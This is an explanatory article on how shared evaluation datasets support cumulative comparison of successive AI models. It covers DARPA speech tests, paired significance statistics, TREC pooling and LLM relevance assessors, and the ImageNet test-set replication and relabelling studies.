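# Shared evaluation datasets and cumulative testing of successive AI models

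## What a shared evaluation dataset is, and what cumulative testing requires

A shared evaluation dataset is a collection of questions, tasks or scenarios that many groups use to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some never change after publication, while others have maintainers who correct and replace the contents. Researchers use these datasets to measure how well a system recognises speech, solves mathematical problems, writes software or refuses dangerous requests, and to compare systems.

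Many of these comparisons are between older and newer models. For example, a developer may announce that its new language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply) scores 83% where the old one scored 80%. How much anyone can learn from this depends on whether both models answered the same questions, whether the same software marked the answers, and whether the old model would still score 80% today. If all three are true, each new result can add to what people learned from earlier models, as measurements do in an established science. Otherwise, the scores are hard to use for anything beyond the announcement.

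### The parts of a test

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on model evaluation gives a simple example. A researcher wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so she chooses a task that should draw on it, multiplying three-digit whole numbers, and writes 1,000 problems such as "Calculate 217 * 384 =".

That question and its scoring rule together make up one item. The rule uses an answer key, the list of correct answers, which here contains 83,328. Software called the harness sends the question to the model, collects the reply and scores it. If the model replies "The product is 83,328.", a harness that accepts only the bare string "83328" marks the reply wrong, while a harness that picks out the last number and drops the comma marks the same reply right.

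A metric then condenses the 1,000 marks into one number. The encyclopedia's example has two metrics. Accuracy is the share of replies that match the key, and mean error is the average distance between the replies and the correct answers. A model that is always off by one gets 0% for accuracy but looks nearly perfect on mean error. An evaluation dataset and its scoring rule become a benchmark once many groups use them to compare systems.

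The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings the tester uses to get the model to perform the task. A model may fail an arithmetic item when the prompt demands an immediate answer but succeed when it has room to work through the steps, and if it has a calculator, the item hardly tests arithmetic. Because a product name can cover several successive models, a careful tester records the snapshot, which is one fixed and dated version. The tester should end up with item-level data, which is the model's response and score on every item, whereas a leaderboard typically shows only the average.

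### The common task method

Speech recognition adopted this way of working early, in large part because of money. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the researcher who led IBM's work on speech, traces the change to a letter that John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published in 1969. Pierce thought that researchers developed elaborate systems without building on one another's results. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. By Liberman's account, the letter helped to halt most speech-recognition research in the United States.

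In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Jelinek's group at IBM was already comparing algorithms on a fixed task with a metric that a computer could calculate, and Wayne adopted this method to compare research groups. Every site received the same training and test material, and the US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, chose the test sentences. At first the aim was mainly to convince sceptics that the programme would not waste its money. Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

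The early tests were small and a little improvised. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the plan for the first one, which used 100 recorded sentences for each site. The company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University took part, and each could use its own scoring software. This caused problems because BBN's system treated "San Diego" as two words where the agreed word list had one, and Carnegie Mellon's output "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". The Bureau responded with standard scoring software for everyone, as described in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988). By June 1988 the test had grown to 300 sentences, and the Bureau was holding back other recordings for future rounds.

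This arrangement of shared data, a shared metric and regular public comparison became known as the common task method. Liberman credits it with making the field easier to enter and with letting many small improvements accumulate over decades. The evaluations also drew voluntary participation from AT&T, as Wayne (1991) mentions in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*.

The method's reputation should be treated with some caution, because it rests largely on the testimony of people close to it. Liberman and Wayne wrote the history that Interactive AI Magazine previewed. Even the preview credits growing datasets, faster computers and years of steady funding too. The tests provided the evidence of progress, but it is hard to say how much of that progress came from shared testing.

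### Four things to hold fixed

Testing is cumulative when researchers can compare a new model's results with earlier ones, and the comparison changes what they believe. The items, the scoring, the test conditions and the identity of the model must stay fixed, or researchers must estimate how much of the difference in scores each change produced. Researchers running the speech tests of the 1980s faced nearly every difficulty this involves.

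An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. If one model scores 80% on last year's questions and another scores 83% on this year's, the difference may only mean that the questions are easier. One way to avoid this is to use a frozen set, a benchmark whose items never change after publication. If maintainers do correct or replace items, each dated version is called an edition, and editions need some items in common to be comparable. Researchers use these shared items, called anchor items, to put scores from two editions on one scale.

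The Bureau tried something like this in October 1987. To show incremental progress, it reused ten sentences from the March test for each of four speakers, choosing ones on which BBN's system had made mistakes. Pallett reports that nobody completed the analysis. The choice of sentences would have complicated it anyway, because a set built from the old system's mistakes can show many gains but very few losses.

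Scoring rules can change even when the test items don't. In 1987, a system was marked wrong if it wrote a homophone of the right word, such as "sail" for "sale". From June 1988, homophones counted as correct in tests where the system had no grammar to help it choose, and Pallett expected scores to rise slightly as a result. Anyone who had kept the October outputs could have rescored them under the new rule to measure the effect. A fixed scoring rule can also treat systems unequally. The researcher Melvyn Hunt simulated the standard scoring software and found it close to exact for a system that got 96% of words right. For a very poor system, whose true rate of omitted words was 26.9%, the software reported 0.16%. Using it to compare omissions between a weak old system and a strong new one would therefore have badly understated the improvement.

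The same test conditions can be hard to define. The Bureau required each site to run its system with and without a grammar and to change nothing else between the two runs. For language models, the same conditions can mean giving every model the same prompt or giving each model the prompt that suits it best. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) chose for consistency to add no special prompting or tools for any model across their collection of more than 70 evaluations. They concede that this may favour some models, because a prompt can happen to suit one better than another. Their choice seems reasonable for tracking models over time, although it may understate what a particular model can do.

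Cumulative testing also requires identifying the model that was tested. In 1987 a speech recogniser ran on its builders' machines, and Pallett could ask them to document the architecture and the hardware. Many current models run only on their developer's servers, where the model behind a name may change or disappear. When Abbas and colleagues try to reproduce published results, they often get different scores because the original researchers did not publish the exact configuration. The missing details include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the endpoint, the address through which the tester reached the model.

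Two further problems can spoil a comparison even when all four conditions hold. The first is contamination, where a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. A model that has seen the items may answer from memory, in which case its score no longer measures the ability the test was meant to measure.

The problem predates training on web text. BBN wrote the sentences from which the first DARPA test was drawn. Both test sites had the full list, and Pallett notes that some of the systems' grammars were fitted to it, including the test sentences. He also warned that heavy reuse of test material to try out different settings "constitutes training on test material". The organisers could, however, see the overlap. When eight of the twelve speakers in the June 1988 test turned up in material that sites might have trained on, researchers met and agreed on a standard training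 set that excluded those speakers. People outside the developer usually can't check a modern language model's training data for such overlap.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. A new model can then be much better than the old one without scoring noticeably higher. MNIST, a 1990s collection of handwritten digits, is a familiar example. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, the best models now misread only a few very unusual digits, and researchers widely consider MNIST too easy. DARPA faced the same problem early on, and by 1991 Wayne was planning to replace the original speech recordings with harder ones.

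### Comparing two releases on the same 500 items

Suppose that, in a properly run comparison, an old release gets 400 of 500 items right (80%) and its successor gets 415 (83%). The successor may be better, or the questions chosen may have happened to favor it. Abbas and colleagues give two ways to calculate this uncertainty, which they take from Evan Miller of Anthropic.

The unpaired calculation treats the two scores as independent samples. With right-or-wrong marks, the standard error of a score p on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N), which comes to 1.79 percentage points for the old release and 1.68 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is then:

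SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.79² + 1.68²) ≈ 2.45 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 4.8 points. The measured gain is 3 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 7.8, and the comparison is inconclusive.

But the two releases answered the same questions, and the unpaired calculation throws that fact away. Suppose the item-level data look like this:

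| | Old release right | Old release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New release right | 385 | 30 |
| New release wrong | 15 | 70 |

The paired calculation takes the difference in score on each item, d, which is +1 on the 30 items that only the new release got right, −1 on the 15 that only the old one got right, and 0 on the other 455. Writing SD_d for the standard deviation of those 500 differences, which is about 0.30:

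SE_paired = SD_d / √N ≈ 0.30 / √500 ≈ 1.3 points

The interval is now about plus or minus 2.6 points, from a gain of 0.4 to a gain of 5.6, so it excludes zero. The averages and the number of tests are unchanged. The interval shrinks because the paired calculation cancels out hard items that both releases fail, which don't show which release is better.

In *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, Gillick and Cox (1989) recommend for simple cases McNemar's test, which uses only the items where two systems disagree. Here the two releases disagree on 45 items, split 30 to 15. If the releases were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Gillick and Cox add that the test requires errors to be independent of one another, which they often are not in connected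 speech. The same problem can arise in a benchmark with ten questions about one passage of text.

Pairing does not always help this much. If the two releases failed on unrelated items, their results would differ on about 151 of the 500 items, splitting roughly 83 to 68, and the paired interval would be just as wide as the unpaired one. Scores of 80% and 83% are consistent with either case. Evaluators can use stored item-level data to distinguish the two, which can make an inconclusive comparison conclusive, but only if someone kept the old release's responses to the same items. To save money, contributors to Abbas and colleagues' collection often check a new evaluation on a random 10–20% of its items, and two random subsets of that size have few items in common.

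Even the narrower interval omits some sources of variation. Language models can answer the same item differently on different runs, so Abbas and colleagues suggest trying 100 items ten times each to find out how many repeats make this variation negligible. Differences between implementations can matter more. Abbas and colleagues count a rebuilt evaluation as matching the published one if its score falls within 5% of the original. That tolerance is wider than the 3-point gain in the example, so comparing one group's score for the old release with another group's score for the new one could mislead even if neither group made an obvious mistake.

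These problems have three main remedies. Evaluators can keep shared records of every response, so that later researchers can pair new results with old ones and rescore both. They can also keep replacing the items, so that models are not tested on questions they have trained on or that have become too easy. Developers can keep old models available, so that anyone can run new tests on them.

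## TREC: text-retrieval collections reused for three decades

The US standards institute NIST, which had run the DARPA speech tests, brought the common task method to search engines in 1992 with the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Each year NIST gives research groups the same documents and search requests, and the groups send back what their systems found. The organisers also hoped that researchers would keep using the test materials long after each conference. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, call a collection reusable if it can fairly evaluate systems that took no part in building it, including systems developed later. This is a demanding standard for a fixed collection, and researchers have been checking since the 1990s whether TREC collections meet it.

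### How NIST builds a collection

A TREC collection has three parts: documents, topics and relevance judgments. The TREC-8 collection of 1999, for example, has about 525,000 documents from the *Financial Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and two US government sources, and 50 topics, each a written statement of something a person wants to know. The relevance judgments record which documents answer each topic, so a topic together with its judgments is equivalent to a test item. A system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic, and TREC calls the full set of lists a run.

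Judging relevance takes the most work. In the first retrieval experiments, people read every document for every topic, but for TREC-8 that would have meant 26 million judgments. TREC instead adopted pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. NIST merges the top documents from many runs (the top 100, for TREC-8) and removes duplicates. A human assessor then judges each document in this pool, and every document outside it counts as not relevant. TREC-8 pooled 71 of the 129 runs it received, so its assessors made 86,830 judgments, about 0.3% of the 26 million.

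Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each return three documents for one topic. Their nine results include only five different documents, d1 to d5, and the assessor finds d1 and d4 relevant. Years later, a new system, D, returns d1, d6 and d7. All three are relevant, but nobody has judged d6 or d7, so they count as irrelevant.

The usual TREC measure is average precision. Writing P(k) for the share of relevant documents among a system's first k results, and R for the number of relevant documents known for the topic:

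AP = (1/R) × the sum of P(k) over every rank k that holds a relevant document

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score across topics. System D scores 1/2 = 0.50 under the original judgments. If an assessor judges d6 and d7 relevant, R rises to four and the score becomes (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75.

| System | Results in order | AP, original judgments | AP, with d6 and d7 judged |
|---|---|---|---|
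| A | d1, d2, d3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | d2, d4, d1 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| C | d5, d1, d4 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| D | d1, d6, d7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

D ties for last place under the original judgments, even though it is the best of the four systems. The other systems' scores halve once the assessor has read d6 and d7, although their results have not changed.

The penalty can be large. Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) examines ANCE, a neural search system, on TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the coronavirus. Assessors had never judged 22.4% of ANCE's top-ten results. Its score on nDCG@10, a measure that gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top, rose from 0.652 to 0.735 once people had judged the unjudged results.

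### Whether old collections are fair to new systems

Zobel (1998) reported the first large check of pooling in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*. For each run that had contributed to a pool, he removed the relevant documents that only that run had found, then scored the run again. The drop in score estimates how much the run would have lost if it had not contributed to the pool. The average drop was 0.5% for the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% for TREC-3, which is too small to change most comparisons between runs.

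Zobel also concluded that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so the collections overestimated recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. The rankings of systems were still reliable. A NIST summary of his study suggests this was because the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics.

People often disagree about whether a document is relevant, and Voorhees tested how much this affects evaluation results in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. According to NIST teaching slides, using different assessors changes the absolute scores but almost always leaves the comparison between systems the same. NIST also warns in the slides against comparing a score on TREC-7 with one on TREC-8, even though the two collections look much alike.

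Pools work less well as collections grow. In 2005 NIST built a collection called AQUAINT from about 1,033,000 news stories, twice as many as its predecessor, and pooled only the top 55 results from each of 50 runs. Most systems searched for the words of the topic, but a run from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research built its queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in the older collection. It found 405 relevant documents that no other run had put in the pool. Without them its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266.

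Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to search systems' tendency to rank documents containing the words of a topic's title first. A bigger collection has more of these documents, and eventually they fill the pool, leaving no room for other kinds of relevant document. Slides from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, describe a "swell" of documents containing topic words, which a fixed pool depth no longer reaches past. The known relevant documents in AQUAINT contained title words more often than those in the older collection on 48 of the 50 topics.

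The far larger collections of 25 million web pages that TREC built in 2004 and 2005 probably have the same bias. Zobel's test is a poor way to detect it, because the test can't reveal a kind of document that none of the runs found. It gave an average change of only 3.9% for the 2005 web collection, but the runs were very similar to one another. In 2006 NIST judged a shallow pool first and then a random sample of further documents, and Soboroff (2007) reports that systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

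These errors tend to rank new systems too low. Assessors have read the top results of the systems in the pool, but a new system gets no credit for relevant documents that nobody judged. Researchers can therefore usually believe the result if a new system beats the old ones on a biased collection, but they can't be sure that it is worse if it loses.

Neural search systems revived this problem because they learn to match text by meaning as well as by shared words, so they might find relevant documents that the systems of the 1990s all missed. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues warned in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) that collections built only from older systems might be unfair to neural ones. They studied shallow pools, which took only the top ten documents from each run.

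Voorhees and colleagues examined the question using TREC-8, a 1999 collection with much deeper pools. They ran three neural systems and two word-matching ones on it, then made new pools from the top 50 results of each of these five runs and of 52 old runs that NIST had kept but never pooled. Assessors who did not know which system had retrieved which document read 3,842 new documents and found only 158 relevant.

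The researchers then ranked all 134 runs twice, once with the original judgments and once with the new ones added. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

For MAP the result was 0.9933, which means that about 30 of the 8,911 pairs among the 134 runs changed order. The neural system monoBERT moved from 52nd to 51st. Rankings on single topics were less stable, and on one topic monoBERT rose 53 places after finding documents that nobody had judged before.

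This is good evidence that TREC-8 is fair, but the neural systems were not very strong. Two of the three scored below BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, because the researchers had not adapted them to news articles. Better versions might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, since a system would have to find many such documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many topics. That seems arithmetically right to me, but nobody can settle it without reading the rest of the collection.

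Much of TREC-8's quality also comes from manual runs, in which people could reword their queries and read results as they searched. These runs contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run had put in the pools. Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and tried to recover them with the neural systems and the leftover automatic runs, but recovered fewer than 100. The finding is therefore weak evidence about collections whose pools were built with less human effort.

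### The improvements that didn't add up

A fair collection allows researchers to compare a new system with all earlier ones, but Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) found in *Improvements That Don't Add Up* that few researchers did so. They collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC collections, from 1998 to 2008 for one conference and from 2004 to 2008 for the other. Dozens of papers claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones. Yet the scores showed little sign that search had improved over the decade, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic run from the original TREC.

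*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, reports that the 108 papers in the survey used 83 different test collections, because researchers kept splitting and recombining 11 original ones. Many researchers ignored free search software that would have given them a tougher comparison. Terrier, one such system, scored 0.248 on TREC-7, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

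The main problem was weak baselines. A typical paper adds one new idea to an existing system and shows that the score goes up. If the existing system is poor, the new idea may only supply something that good systems already have. Ten papers can each report a real gain this way without the gains adding up to a better search engine.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this by switching standard techniques on and off in one search engine. The gains added up on average, but each technique's benefit depended on which others were running. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) later tested six newer techniques on 71 runs from TREC's web track. A significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of the effect on a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse.

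Kharazmi and colleagues also found that readers had drawn too strong a conclusion from the 2009 survey. Its best-known graphs compared systems that saw only a topic's title with a TREC record usually set by systems that saw the full description. Published title-only systems had beaten TREC's best title-only score more than once on every collection they re-examined, and on two of the collections most published results had beaten it. Search had therefore improved more than the graphs suggested, although many papers did use weak baselines.

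Ten years after the survey, papers were still comparing new methods with weak baselines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) gathered scores from 109 papers that used Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with 249 usable topics. The median run at the original event had scored 0.258 and the best 0.333. A third of the papers used a baseline below that median. Only six reported a score above the best run, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009.

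The group then added five neural models to a well-tuned word-matching system. That system scored 0.3033 on its own, better than 86 of the 109 papers. Only one model, DRMM, improved the score significantly, to 0.3152. DRMM's original paper had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, about twice the gain over this stronger baseline.

This test covered five particular implementations, all trained on TREC's small supply of judgments. Neural systems did better with more training data. Yilmaz and colleagues report that most neural systems beat traditional ones at a 2019 TREC event that supplied large-scale training data, and Voorhees and colleagues mention later neural results on Robust04 that exceed the best run of 2004. Researchers could measure both the long plateau and the later gains on the same unchanged collection.

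### EvaluatIR and the stored runs

*EvaluatIR* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) presented a practical remedy, a website where researchers could compare their own runs with a large public database of earlier ones. Reviewers could check a paper's claims against the database, and anyone could see whether scores were rising over the years. The site's creators recognized that researchers might avoid it because few new methods looked competitive with established systems, so authors who used it would risk having their papers rejected.

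EvaluatIR does not seem to have come into regular use. Its later history is poorly documented, but in 2016 Kharazmi and colleagues still complained that the field did not track its best scores. In 2019 Yang and colleagues had to search fourteen years of publications and extract the scores themselves, work the database was meant to spare them.

NIST's own archive of runs has lasted much better. Voorhees and colleagues could rescore all 129 TREC-8 submissions after more than twenty years because NIST had kept the ranked lists, and Kharazmi and colleagues drew their 71 baselines from the same kind of record. For many later papers, only the average scores are easy to find. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023) describes a platform that stores the search software itself so that others can rerun it. The platform can also run the software in a sealed environment, where its developers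 never see the test data.

### Language models as assessors

Large language models have reopened the question of who should make relevance judgments. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) argue that a model could cut costs by automating much of the work, since human assessors need pay, clear guidelines, coordination and quality checks. A model could also judge d6 and d7 on the day system D appeared, which would fix the main weakness of pooling.

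The study tested this during TREC 2024, in an evaluation of systems that retrieve documents and use them to write answers. It compared judgments by NIST's assessors with those of UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade documents, and with mixtures of the two. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace the human assessors for ranking systems. The mixed methods cost more than full automation and brought no obvious benefit.

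Two judges can rank systems in the same order while disagreeing about which documents are relevant. The human assessors in the study applied stricter standards than UMBRELA did. A lenient judge may raise every system's score by a similar amount without changing their order, but it may also favour systems that return plausible documents which don't quite answer the question.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute that the evidence supports full replacement. Their central objection is circularity. A search system can use a language model to reorder its results before returning them, and if the same model also judges the results, the documents it rates highly will be at the top. Suppose the judge in the earlier example wrongly accepts d5. A system that makes the same mistake will rank d5 highly and get credit for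 it, while a better system that leaves d5 out will do worse by comparison. Clarke and Dietz simulated every system using UMBRELA for its final reordering and found that this could distort the rankings of the systems.

High agreement in 2024 doesn't answer this objection, because builders had not yet had years to optimise their systems for the judge. Once a model's judgments become the standard, builders have a strong incentive to train on them. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) points to a cruder weakness: the text of a document can itself mislead the model.

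Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, accepts that models can help with assessment but opposes prompting them to generate the judgments. He also co-authored the large TREC study, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups of researchers. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) takes a middle position and asks when assessors should ask a model for help. *LLMs as Assessors* (January 2026) asks whether a model that gives the right label does so for the right reason. This matters for a collection meant to last decades, because a model that labels today's documents correctly by relying on surface clues may mislabel the documents that later kinds of search systems find.

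## ImageNet: what happened when the test set was rebuilt

While the main worry about TREC collections was that they might undervalue new kinds of system, image recognition researchers worried that their test sets might overvalue the newest ones. They had tuned systems against the same public test images for about a decade, so the newest systems might score well only because their builders had learned what worked on those particular images. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch and ran existing systems on the new images.

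### Collecting and labelling the photographs

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words. *Datasets* recounts that the creators searched Flickr and similar sites for photographs of each category, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the results. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years. "ImageNet" now usually means the data for a 2012 competition, in which a system assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds. Most researchers test on its 50,000 validation images and report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the system's first guess matches the label.

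The workers looked at a grid of candidate photographs for one category, such as "goldfish", and ticked the ones that showed it. Several workers judged each photograph, and the creators kept those that a convincing majority had ticked. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers only confirmed or rejected a single proposed label. A photograph of a laptop on a desk could therefore enter the set as "desk", and a system that answered "laptop" would be marked wrong.

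### Why repeated testing should have worn it out

Textbooks tell researchers to lock test data away until the end of a project. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Benjamin Recht and Moritz Hardt explain that once researchers have used earlier test scores to design a system, the test data are no longer independent of it, and the usual statistical guarantees fail. In practice, everyone downloaded the test images and used them constantly. CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures in ten categories, appears in more than 15,000 papers, and each paper may rest on many unreported trials. The fear was adaptive overfitting, in which designers keep reacting to test scores and their systems improve on the test set but not on new images.

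Suppose researchers fix k systems before seeing any scores and then test them all on n items. Each score differs from the system's true accuracy by chance, and the largest of these errors grows like:

√((ln k)/n)

For 1,000 systems and 50,000 images, this is about 1.2 percentage points. Testing a million systems would raise it only to 1.7.

If researchers see each score before they design the next system, the worst case grows much faster:

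√(k/n)

With the same numbers, this is about 14 points. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only the rough size of the problem.

An example shows how the second kind of error builds up. Suppose someone takes a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions without knowing any of the answers. She submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses and learns the score of each. She then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that each sheet is very slightly more than half right, and answers each question by majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. The majority vote scores about 54.5% on this test but would still score 50% on a new one. Nobody builds image classifiers this way, but a researcher who keeps every change that raises the test score is doing something similar.

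### The new test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedures for building the test sets as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and at least ten Mechanical Turk workers checked each one under the original instructions. The researchers then chose 10,000 of the photographs. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling that paid students had done originally.

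Every system they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss with about five years of progress. But the order of the systems hardly changed, as these five ImageNet results show:

| System | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
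| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A system that scores 70% on the original images should therefore score 57.5% on the new ones, and a system that scores 80% should score 68.6%. Ten points of progress on the old test corresponded to about eleven on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Later systems lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their builders had more years of test scores to react to.

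Chance could not explain the drop either, since it accounts for at most about one point with 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new photographs were a little harder. To check, they made two more test sets from the same pool, changing only the selection frequency, which is the share of workers who had ticked each photograph. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the photographs workers ticked most often, and 11.8 points lower for the set matched to the original. Choosing differently among correctly labelled photographs moved the scores by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the neural networks that came after AlexNet, the landmark 2012 system.

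That was puzzling because the new photographs should have been about as easy as the old ones. Workers had ticked photographs in the matched set slightly more often than the originals, 73% of the time compared with 71%.

### A statistical error in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that noise in the workers' judgments explained most of the drop in accuracy. Suppose eight out of ten workers tick a photograph. If it comes from ImageNet, it has already passed one round of checks, so it is probably at least as clear as that score suggests. A raw Flickr search returns many poor matches, so a Flickr photograph with eight ticks is more likely to have scored too high by chance. Matching photographs by the share of workers who ticked them therefore tends to pair ImageNet images with slightly worse Flickr ones.

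In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculate how far this pulls the rebuilt set back towards the raw search results. With n workers per photograph, the new set is a mixture of the intended photographs and raw ones, and the raw share is:

(α + β)/(n + α + β)

Here α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the Flickr pool. If both are 2, the raw share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty. Adding workers reduces the error, but some remains with any finite number of them.

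The researchers then showed photographs from both test sets to new workers, 40 per photograph. The workers ticked the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder even though it had been matched to the original. After correction, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This supports Recht and colleagues' view that harder photographs caused most of the drop, but it also weakens one of their arguments against overfitting. In Engstrom and colleagues' analysis, the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so later systems no longer had a clear extra advantage on the new images. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting, because nobody can separate it from other small differences between the two sets. Still, even at the low end of that margin, a ten-point gain on the old test corresponded to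 about nine points on the new one, so most of the decade's progress was real.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledged that their comparison would have missed the effect of test-set reuse if it had inflated every system's score by the same amount. Ruling that out requires two test sets drawn from the same source at the same time. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, has many such pairs. A public set ranks entrants during the competition, and a private one decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined about a hundred of these competitions and found little evidence of overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking was also a very good guide to the private one. But Kaggle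 competitions usually last months, so they can't show what a decade of reuse does.

Researchers have several explanations for why the worst case didn't happen. One is that they mostly publish a result only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Avrim Blum and Hardt built this rule into an algorithm called the Ladder and proved that it keeps the record score accurate. Another explanation is that the systems were too alike to exploit the test set in many different ways. Recht and colleagues' results could not distinguish between these two explanations. Having many categories may also help. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes.

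The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 studies tested image classifiers from the 2010s and earlier, nearly all trained on the same images, and they provide little direct evidence about current language models.

### Relabelling the old photographs

Rebuilding the test set showed that the systems could handle new photographs, but the original and rebuilt sets were labelled in similar ways. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the original validation images, and estimated that these removed more than half of the labelling mistakes. Systems that did better on the old labels generally did better on the new ones too, but the link had weakened over time. The latest systems' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

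At that point, gains on the old test become hard to interpret, because a system can score higher either by recognising more objects or by learning how the original workers tended to choose between "desk" and "laptop". ImageNet's training images came from the same labelling process, so a system can learn those tendencies without seeing the test images.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 12% of the labels are wrong. A system would therefore have to repeat some of those errors to score above about 88% on the original labels. They also found that a third of the validation images show objects from more than one category, while 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

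Correcting the labels raises accuracy by up to 1.2 points for systems trained on labelled images, but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text. A likely reason is that the language models had less opportunity to learn ImageNet's labelling habits. Faulty labels can therefore distort comparisons between old and new kinds of system, even if they barely affect comparisons between systems of the same kind. Volkov and colleagues found that most researchers still use the 2012 labels, and that the faults carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet. The answer keys of language benchmarks also contain errors.

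### The case for trusting rankings

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt draws a positive lesson from this history, arguing that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models. Accuracy figures do not carry over even to a similar dataset, but the order of the models usually does. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 largely do well on ImageNet too, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets.

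The most demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

This would explain how the field made so much progress while ignoring the textbook advice about test data. Researchers comparing two designs mainly need to know which is better. According to Hardt, they can learn that from a public test set that thousands of others have used, even if its photographs are unusually easy and nobody should take its percentages literally. Someone choosing a design for a new task can use the same ranking without repeating all the experiments.

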